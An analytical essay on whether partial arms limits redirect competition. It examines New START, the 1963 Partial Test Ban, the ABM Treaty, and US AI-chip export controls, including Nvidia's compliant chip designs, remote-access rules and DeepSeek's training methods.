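New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the limits and changed what was counted. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) gives the limits as 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty text published by NTI, an American security organisation, counts the warheads actually on each missile. Inspectors could visit bases to check them.

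For bombers, the new rule was looser than the old one, since each deployed bomber counted as a single warhead. Imagine a force of 640 missiles carrying 1,490 warheads, and 60 bombers that can each carry 20 cruise missiles. If the missiles carry the same number of warheads that START I would have attributed to them, the totals are:

| | On missiles | On bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START count | 1,490 | 60 | 1,550 |
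| START I count, for American bombers | 1,490 | 600 | 2,090 |
| What the force can carry | 1,490 | 1,200 | 2,690 |

The force exactly meets New START's limit, although it can carry 1,140 more weapons than the treaty counts. Undercounting bombers' weapons made some sense, because bombers take hours to reach their targets, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack, and neither country normally kept them loaded.

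The change of units makes the treaty's reductions hard to judge. A State Department fact sheet, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, puts the new warhead limit 74% below START I's. But a missile that START I counted as eight warheads might carry only four, and New START would count it as four even if no warheads had been removed. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, a critical article, makes a fairer comparison with the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which called for 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. A country already at 1,700 needed to remove only 150 to comply with New START, and the bomber rule might have made even that unnecessary.

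States do not always expand into whatever a treaty leaves uncounted. Under New START, the United States did not buy more bombers and fill them with cruise missiles. Heather Williams's *Three Truths About the End of New START*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in February 2026, finds that American nuclear forces have stayed level or shrunk since 2010.

New START also dropped START I's rule about destroying release platforms. The United States could therefore take warheads off its missiles, store them and put them back later. Williams quotes a former Pentagon official's estimate that putting them back would "roughly double" the number deployed.

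### Did New START redirect Russia?

The treaty left several Russian weapons uncounted, including short-range nuclear weapons, which no treaty has ever capped. Most Western estimates give Russia between 1,000 and 2,000 of these and the United States about 200. Poseidon, a giant torpedo unrelated to the American missile of the same name, and Burevestnik, a cruise missile, are newer weapons whose nuclear power gives them almost unlimited range. Vladimir Putin presented both in a speech in March 2018 and announced successful tests of them in October 2025. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, notes that Russia has refused to discuss with the United States its strategic weapons that fall outside New START.

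Costlow suggests that New START's caps "may have inadvertently shifted arms competition for Russia" towards intermediate-range missiles and short-range nuclear weapons. The timing partly fits, since Russia's build-up of short-range weapons became a major American concern after 2010.

One difficulty is that New START required Russia to give up very little. Russia declared 521 deployed missiles and bombers in the treaty's first data exchange, in February 2011, already 179 below the limit. It declared 540 in the last data it published, in September 2022. Williams reports that Russia's submarine missiles have increased by over 20% since 2010, and New START counted all of them. Russia could have legally built more long-range missiles if it wanted them. The warhead limit was tighter, since Russia declared 1,537 warheads in 2011 and 1,549 in 2022, one below the maximum. That limit may have kept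 some warheads off Russian missiles, but this is a weak reason to develop a new shorter-range weapon.

The intermediate-range missile also came too early to be a response to New START. Coats said that Russia probably began developing it by the mid-2000s, and in February 2007, before New START existed, Putin complained publicly that several other countries had missiles of this kind while Russia and the United States could not. The INF Treaty banned these missiles, so Russia was breaking an agreement rather than moving into an unregulated category. Its willingness to do so suggests that it wanted the missile for its own sake, probably to threaten targets in Europe and Asia.

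Russia's reliance on short-range nuclear weapons goes back even further. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's conventional forces were far weaker than NATO's, and in 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That weakness explains its reliance on short-range weapons better than a cap on intercontinental missiles does.

Putin blamed American missile defence for Poseidon and Burevestnik, saying that Russia had begun to develop new weapons after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Blaming Washington suited him, but the weapons' designs support his explanation. Poseidon, a torpedo, travels under missile defences, and Burevestnik, a cruise missile with unlimited range, can fly around them. If Russia had only wanted to deliver more warheads than New START allowed, ordinary cruise missiles on ships or bombers would have been far cheaper.

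So New START probably did little to push Russia toward unregulated weapons. Costlow's case would be stronger if Russia had reached the treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers before turning to them.

### After New START

New START had been failing for years before it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year, though without inspections or exchanges of data. Messmer thinks Putin mainly wanted to avoid the cost of an arms race during the war in Ukraine.

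President Donald Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his government called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those months passed without a treaty. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time.

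On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits. That morning Trump had said that China would stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". As of December 2026 there are no negotiations between any of the three, and for the first time in over fifty years no agreement limits American or Russian strategic weapons.

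If New START was holding back strategic missiles and pushing effort elsewhere, its end should lead the United States and Russia to put more into those missiles and less into the weapons it left unregulated. Ten months after the treaty ended, it is far too early to tell whether this is happening, and without inspections outsiders will find it harder to see warheads going back onto missiles. China also complicates the comparison, since its ICBM force has grown by 88% since 2010 and the United States may now build in response to China instead of Russia.

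### The fall in warheads after 1986

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made most of the cuts. This seems to count against the idea that limits redirect competition, because the two countries signed their strictest treaties in these years and their arsenals shrank by more than four-fifths.

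Short-range nuclear weapons are the best test, since no treaty limited their number. That number fell sharply, when it should have grown if competition had moved out of the limited categories. In September and October 1991, President George H. W. Bush and then Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw most of these weapons, without negotiating a treaty. The Soviet Union had well over 10,000 of them at the time, several times as many as Russia has now.

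But if these weapons could disappear without a treaty, the treaties may not explain much of the decline in the weapons they covered either. Costlow makes this argument about the INF Treaty, writing that Reagan's negotiating position changed little between 1983 and 1987, while Gorbachev's rise changed the politics completely. Russia could not have afforded to keep its old missiles in service in the 1990s, with or without a treaty. START I still made the cuts easier to trust, and its rules on counting and destroying weapons made them harder to reverse.

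The end of the Cold War therefore disproves only the strongest version of the claim, that every partial limit pushes competition somewhere else. A limit cannot redirect competition between two governments that no longer want to compete. The years from 1972 to 1986 are a better guide to what happens when governments still want to compete. In those years, both countries observed the limits on launchers and kept adding warheads.

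## Two comparison cases: the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty

The Washington Treaty and SALT I are the standard examples of redirection because critics of arms control chose them, and critics naturally look for treaties that seem to have backfired. Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, urged US senators to review the history of American arms control before voting on a new treaty. He thought it would show that badly conceived agreements often lead to bad outcomes. A list of bad outcomes, however long, can't show how often such agreements lead to them.

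Suppose governments had signed thirty partial treaties and six of them had redirected competition. The true rate would be 20%, but a critic who collected only the six would find redirection every time. To measure the rate, one would have to list all the partial treaties before looking at their results.

Two more cases can't establish that rate either, but they can answer narrower questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows whether a treaty has failed if the rivals move into the category it left unregulated. The ABM Treaty of 1972 left very few categories unregulated, so it shows whether broad coverage prevents redirection.

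### Why underground tests stayed legal

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere from 1953 to 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. The worst accident came in 1954, when an American bomb called Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 8. Its radioactive fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and alarmed people around the world.

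The three governments stopped testing in November 1958 and tried to negotiate a ban on all tests. Underground explosions were the main obstacle, because they can look like small earthquakes. That summer, a conference of experts had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, but only 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The United States at first wanted about 20 visits a year, and President John F. Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union would accept two or three at most.

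The gap arose partly because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that no one found the error for several years.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted to go on testing. They argued in April 1963 that the country needed "an energetic test program in all environments" to stay ahead, but later accepted the treaty on conditions that covered further testing and better monitoring. The three governments signed it on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground, so negotiators had again left out an activity that a powerful party wanted to continue.

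### Where the tests went

The test counts below come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests. The last column shows how much strontium-90, a long-lived radioactive substance in fallout, settled worldwide each year, in petabecquerels (PBq), a unit of radioactivity.

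| Year | US, atmosphere | US, underground | Soviet, atmosphere | Soviet, underground | Strontium-90 (PBq) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 | 32.7 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.8 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.9 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 | 19.4 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 | 63.2 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 108 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 | 76.9 |
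| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 | 41.8 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 | 19.8 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 | 10.3 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 | 11.0 |
| 1969 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 19 | 10.7 |
| 1970 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 16 | 12.4 |

In the seven years up to 1963, the two countries carried out 450 tests, 318 of them in the atmosphere or under water. In the next seven years they carried out 424, all underground. Atmospheric and underwater tests fell by 318 and underground tests rose by 292, an apparent redirected share of 92%.

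The treaty's real effect was probably smaller, because the American move underground had started earlier. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, Kennedy responded that month with underground tests and put off atmospheric ones until the following spring. War on the Rocks' *Trump's Nuclear Test Would Risk Everything to Gain Nothing* notes that better underground methods had by then relieved some of the pressure to test in the atmosphere. The United States carried out 57 underground tests in 1962 and 43 in 1963, then averaged 45 a year for the rest of the decade. So the treaty ended American atmospheric testing without raising the rate of underground testing. Without the treaty, some of those underground tests might have moved back into the atmosphere, since testing underground cost more.

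The Soviet Union is a much clearer case of redirection. It had tested underground only twice before the treaty, and did so 110 times in the next seven years. Even so, its total number of tests fell from 188 to 110.

### Fallout

The strontium figures come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, an annex to the 2000 report of the United Nations committee on atomic radiation. It estimates that the average annual dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts per person and had dropped below 0.006 by the 1990s. Natural sources give people about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so the average dose from fallout was never large. But it reached everyone on Earth, and Burr and Montford cite a US government study that tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

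Fallout peaked a year after the tests did because debris stays in the atmosphere for more than a year on average. Strontium-90 then fell by about 90% in four years. The treaty wasn't the only cause of the drop, since testing had been exceptionally heavy in 1961 and 1962, and fallout had also fallen sharply during the pause that began in 1958. But that pause was voluntary, and it collapsed. None of the three signatories tested in the atmosphere again after 1963.

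Strontium-90 levels stopped declining after 1967 largely because France and China had refused to sign the test ban. Together they carried out 69 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980. Chinese tests became the largest source of new strontium-90 in the northern hemisphere, and French tests were the largest source in the southern hemisphere until 1976. This was a problem of membership rather than redirection, because neither country was responding to a limit on itself.

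Underground tests also did some harm. The UN annex reports that 32 of them in Nevada leaked enough radioactive material to contaminate land outside the test site. But rock contained most of the debris, and the average underground test was about a seventeenth as powerful as the average atmospheric test. All countries together carried out 543 atmospheric tests with a total yield of 440 megatons, and 1,876 underground tests with a total yield of 90 megatons.

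The number of tests that moved underground hardly mattered for public health. Even if every banned test had moved there, making the redirected share 100%, most of the fallout would still have disappeared. The redirected share measures how much activity moves, but not how harmful that activity is in its new place.

The treaty did much less to slow weapons development, which many of its supporters had also wanted. After 1963 the United States conducted another 683 underground tests and the Soviet Union another 494. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but conclude that it "facilitated superpower nuclear arms development" by making underground tests routine. The treaty didn't stop new countries from getting the bomb either, although that was one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a ban. China first tested a bomb in 1964, and India tested one underground in 1974.

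By removing most of the fallout from testing, the treaty may have made a complete ban harder to achieve, because fallout had driven much of the public campaign against testing. Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996, after the last Soviet test in 1990 and the last American test in 1992. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, that ban was still not in force in October 2025 because nine of the countries that must ratify it had not done so.

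### A treaty with few gaps

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads with radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, the same day as the freeze on offensive launchers. Its negotiators had evidently thought about how each side might get around a simple limit on interceptors. This is how the treaty dealt with the main possibilities, according to NTI:

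| Way around the limit | The treaty's rule |
|---|---|
| Build more sites | Two per country, at least 1,300 km apart; a protocol of 1974 allows only one |
| Put more interceptors at each site | At most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors |
| Put them on ships, aircraft, satellites or vehicles | No development, testing or deployment |
| Give an interceptor several warheads, or reload launchers quickly | No development, testing or deployment |
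| Adapt other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles | No giving them this ability or testing them for it |
| Use early-warning radars to guide interceptors | New ones only on the country's edge, facing outward |
| Invent a new kind of system, such as a laser | The two governments must discuss specific limits |

According to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*, both countries could still develop defences against shorter-range missiles and do research that stopped short of testing the banned systems. *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces the permission for research to Laird, the secretary of defense, and his deputy, David Packard. They thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defence than anything the Soviet Union could build, and wanted the treaty to hold the Soviets back until then. Their opponents in the government wanted to ban ABM systems outright, partly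 because a complete ban on testing would have been easier to verify.

### Thirty years under the treaty

The United States had planned 12 ABM sites, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. It finished one, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow.

The treaty accounts for only some of the 11 American sites that were never built. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the programme's first phase, which had only two sites, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard then supported strict limits to hold the Soviet Union to the small number that Congress would allow. By 1971 they believed that Congress would pay for four sites. On that estimate, the treaty and its 1974 protocol prevented three American sites, or only one if Congress would have stopped at two. The closure of Grand Forks suggests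 that the United States did not much want even the one site it was allowed.

The clearest violation of the ABM Treaty was a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, where the treaty did not allow new early-warning radars. American satellites photographed it under construction in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty. The radar would have been little use for shooting down American missiles. Building it was also cheating rather than redirection, because the treaty banned such a radar there.

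In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a much larger missile defence that might include weapons in space. His administration argued that the treaty's wording allowed tests of some new kinds of system, which set off a fierce dispute. The technology was not ready for deployment, and the treaty was still in force when Reagan left office. The programme may count as redirection into research, since Laird and Packard had kept research legal so that the United States could use it later. But it began 11 years after the treaty, and Reagan's hope of protecting the whole country explains it better than the limit on sites does.

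By the late 1990s many American conservatives thought missile defense technology was ready, and small missile arsenals in hostile countries had given them a new reason to want it. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton's government proposed amending the ABM Treaty to allow a site in Alaska with 100 interceptors, but Russia refused. In July 2001 a Pentagon review found that planned tests with ship-based radars and other equipment could violate the treaty. President George W. Bush announced in December that the United States would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

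The next day the Pentagon announced that it would build silos for interceptors in Alaska by 2004. It also planned to begin deploying interceptors on ships in 2004 or 2005 and to test a laser carried by an aircraft, both of which the treaty had banned. The speed of the change is good evidence that the ban had held these programmes back, at least in its last years.

### Saved, or spent on offensive weapons?

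If the treaty left few substitutes within missile defence, the effort might have gone into offensive missiles instead. Scoville thought that money saved on missile defence often went there. Such redirection would be damaging, because the treaty was supposed to restrain those missiles. According to the State Department's account, reproduced by Atomic Archive, competition in defences had threatened to drive offensive competition "to still greater heights", since each side would need more warheads to get past the other's interceptors.

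The treaty could therefore have increased offensive forces by freeing money for them, or limited them by reducing the need for them. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, calls the idea that arms control moderated the Soviet build-up "questionable at best". The warhead counts support him, but both countries had begun their MIRV programmes before 1972, so the counts don't show that the treaty caused the growth.

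The ABM Treaty seems to have had little effect on offensive weapons. The most likely exceptions are the new programmes the Pentagon obtained in return for supporting the 1972 agreements. The United States probably saved most of the money it would have spent on defensive sites.

### The other agreement signed that day

The launcher freeze is the best comparison for judging whether the ABM Treaty's broad coverage made the difference. The same two leaders signed both agreements on the same day, and their countries used the same satellites and radars to check compliance. The freeze let each side put several warheads on a missile, and both deployed thousands of warheads this way. The ABM Treaty banned interceptors with several independently guided warheads, and neither country deployed any while the treaty was in force.

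Broad coverage does not fully explain the ABM Treaty's success, however. Both governments wanted missiles with MIRVs, while Congress only reluctantly funded two ABM sites. It is much easier to ban every version of a weapon when nobody is eager to build it, and the ABM Treaty might have had as many gaps as the launcher freeze if defences had worked better in 1972.

The ABM Treaty's broad coverage also made it harder to keep once a party wanted a defence it banned. A navy that wanted more warships in 1925 could build heavy cruisers and remain within the Washington Treaty. By 2001 the United States wanted a defence of its whole territory, which Article I ruled out in any form, so it had to persuade Russia to change the treaty or leave it. Its withdrawal also ended the limits on Russia's defences, and the next day Russia abandoned START II, a separate treaty to reduce offensive weapons.

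## US chip export controls and the responses to them

No treaty has limited the computing power used for AI. The closest real-world case is a series of US export rules that have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issues the rules.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's first rule, described the new restriction as "unilateral". China never agreed to it and got nothing in return, so it has no reason to comply and no duty to report what it has. Chinese developers may therefore look harder for ways around the limit than the members of a treaty would. But the United States can also change the rules on its own. It closed the first gap in about a year, while the naval powers took eight years to limit the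 number of cruisers.

US export controls are less restrictive than a compute cap would be. They limit what companies may sell to China, but Chinese developers may still use as many chips as they already own or can buy from Chinese factories. The controls also involve a third party with its own interests, Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers and twice redesigned its products to stay just within the rules.

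### Slower links

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, so slow links between them leave the chips waiting. The rule of October 2022 required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, for any chip that met both of these tests:

1. It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips.
2. Its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800. A chip could reach this with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

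Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, barely met the thresholds for US export controls, with links of 600 GB/s and a performance score of about 4,990. The newer H100 far exceeded both thresholds.

A chip that met only one test needed no licence under this rule. Nvidia therefore made versions of the two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations at the same speed but had slower links, of 400 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, confirms that the H800's links are slower than the H100's "for regulatory compliance". DeepSeek trained its models on H800s.

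These chips are better evidence that a limit influenced a design than the 10,000-ton cruisers were, because no customer would choose slower links between chips for their own sake. American naval designers had already wanted cruisers of that size before the Washington Treaty.

### Total performance and density

A year later the bureau concluded that chips outside the first rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the test of link speed. It kept the old score under the name "total processing performance" and added "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. These are the limits for chips meant for data centres:

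| Total processing performance | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau, which may object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau, which may object |

The density test was meant to stop customers from buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. Suppose an 800-square-millimetre chip scores 6,000, which gives it a density of 7.5. If the manufacturer splits the design into three smaller chips, each scores only 2,000 but still needs a licence because its density is still 7.5. Splitting it into four would lower each chip's score to 1,500, which is low enough to avoid the licence requirement, but the customer would then have to connect four times as many chips.

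Nvidia's answer was the H20. By the company's specifications, it compares with the two earlier chips like this:

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations per second, at 16 bits | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Total processing performance | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

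The H20's score is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is below the limit of 3.2. Its links run at full speed again because the new rule no longer covered link speed.

Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. This matters most for inference, when a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Zhao and colleagues explain that for each token, the chip reads a lot of stored data but does little arithmetic with it, so it spends much of its time waiting for its memory. The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed, so it is poor for training, but it can generate text as fast as the H100 or faster.

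Under the 2023 rule, Chinese companies could buy chips for running AI models (inference) much more easily than chips for training them. It is harder to tell whether they did more inference as a result, because demand for inference was rising everywhere. The South China Morning Post cites a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that inference will need more computing than training worldwide by 2030.

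The American government noticed the gap, and in April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered other chips with the same memory bandwidth or link speed. The government relented that summer, and in January 2026 it loosened the rules much further. According to Compute Law Blog, the bureau now reviews exports from the United States case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100, qualifies for this review.

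The January rule also limited quantity. The first two rules had limited the quality of each chip, but a Chinese company could buy as many H800s or H20s as it could afford while they were legal. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must now show that the total performance of the chips it sends is at most half that of the chips US customers received.

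### Renting chips abroad

Instead of buying a chip, a developer can rent one in another country and send its data there over the internet.

The bureau's rule of October 2023 already cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The rule dealt with the purchases. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that since November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to send such chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The bureau only asked cloud companies for comments on renting. For the next three years, a Chinese company could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia unless the seller had a licence, but it could rent them from a local owner.

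At least part of this is probably redirection in the strict sense. Chinese companies have customers in South-East Asia and would have used some data centres there anyway. But a company that trains a model for the Chinese market has little reason to do it abroad other than the export controls.

The United States closed much of this gap with a new rule on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing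 performance. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the customer is, with an exception for American companies.

The threshold of twelve million units is equivalent to about 760 H100s or H800s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, or 2.7 times the threshold. But the threshold applies to how much computing a data centre provides at once, not to how long a customer uses it. V3's training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which is two months on 2,048 chips or five months on 760. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model of V3's size in a rented data centre without anyone needing a licence under this rule, although V3 is now two years old and the leading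 models need far more computing.

A company might also try to split its Chinese business among many small data centres. The bureau expected this, and counts "linked" data centres together if they share their work over a network. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If companies respond as Nvidia did, some will soon offer Chinese customers sites just below 12 million units. The rule has been in force for about two weeks, so nobody can tell yet whether they will.

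### Training on a rival's outputs

The export rules apply to hardware, so they do not cover distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model can then learn from answers that a rival developer used a great deal of computing to produce.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) is based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company reports, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations were distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs) in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the chip restrictions. American officials treat distillation as a way of taking American companies' work, while Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July 2026 as a standard technique. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, but it is common and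 not itself illegal.

Reuters also found disagreement over how much it matters. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Chip scarcity makes distillation more attractive, but so does its low cost. A developer that is behind would want to train on the leading model's outputs even if it could buy any chip. The export controls probably increased distillation without causing most of it. Because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, it helps a developer stay close to the leader but is much less useful for getting ahead.

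### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as the best models of its time, and the company reported a training cost of only $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that the chip restrictions had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. If they are right, the controls redirected competition into algorithms, and a compute cap might do the same.

DeepSeek's engineers did adapt V3 to the H800. It is a "mixture of experts", a model made up of many smaller networks of which only a few work on each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes groups of eight chips, joined by Nvidia's fast links within each server and by a slower network between servers. Three design choices reduced the time that chips spent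 waiting for one another:

- *No tensor parallelism in training.* This common method splits each calculation among several chips, which then have to combine their results at every step. Zhao and colleagues write that it was too inefficient with the H800's slower links.
- *Calculating and communicating at the same time.* A scheduling method called DualPipe lets the chips work on one batch of data while they send another.
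- *Fewer destinations.* V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 specialised experts, which sit on eight servers. The engineers made the model choose experts on at most four of them, which halves the heaviest possible traffic between servers.

Only the first of these follows directly from the export rule. The other two mainly deal with traffic between servers, which the rule had not slowed. A developer with H100s would have had much the same problem, though giving up tensor parallelism may have made it worse for DeepSeek. These methods also left less of each chip for calculation, since up to 20 of its 132 processing units handled communication during training. The work was ingenious, but much of it went into recovering speed that an unrestricted buyer would have had from the start.

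V3's larger savings come mostly from its mixture-of-experts design and have little to do with the links. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for a Meta model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token. Google had trained very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, before any of these export rules, and the French company Mistral, which could buy any chips it wanted, released one a year before V3.

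DeepSeek also did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. No large open model had been trained this way before, but Nvidia's software already supported it. Another technique, predicting several tokens at once, came from researchers at Meta.

The total amount of computing was also unremarkable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that a model of V3's size and design should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, slightly less than the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

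Meta's example offers some support for the claim, because a company with plenty of chips chose a design that needed ten times as much computing per token. But DeepSeek had a reason to economise that was unrelated to the export controls. It was a small company competing with much richer ones, and Zhao and colleagues present their methods as a way for smaller teams to keep up.

DeepSeek's own publications describe the shortage mostly as a handicap. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over two thousand. A year after V3, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs", which the company planned to fix with more computing. V3.2 was also less efficient by one measure than Gemini 3.0 Pro from Google, which had abundant chips.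 According to the same report, V3.2 typically needed more tokens to produce an answer of the same quality.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said a shortage of high-end hardware was limiting how many users it could serve, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), still places V4 behind the leading American models in academic knowledge.

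DeepSeek has kept finding ways to use less computing. By September its smaller *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) matched the basic version of the largest V4 model while using far fewer parameters for each token. But developers everywhere make such gains, and finding them takes computing, so a chip shortage can also slow the search. The export rules clearly influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but there is little evidence that the rules made the company more efficient than it would have been with more chips.

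### Chips made in China

Chinese developers can also buy Chinese chips, which the rules cannot prevent. The most important are Huawei's Ascend chips. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race* reports that the newest of them clearly outperforms the H20 but not the H200, and that Huawei aimed to ship about 750,000 chips of this generation in 2026. The main obstacle is manufacturing capacity. The October 2022 rule partly blocked this route from the start because it also restricted equipment for making advanced chips.

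It is unclear how far the move has gone. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train V4, while the South China Morning Post wrote at the time that the best Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. Both could be true if DeepSeek used Ascend chips for only part of the training.

Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the export rules, and the Chinese government already wanted China to make its own chips. Because of the restrictions, Huawei has gained customers who would probably have preferred Nvidia. This is redirection, although it sped up a programme already under way.

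### The gap in December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best downloadable models lag behind the best publicly available closed models, whose developers do not release them for download. For each downloadable model, he found when a closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached its score 93 days earlier.

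The gap grows until the next release, so its size depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November, down from 95 days for its earlier Kimi K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger.

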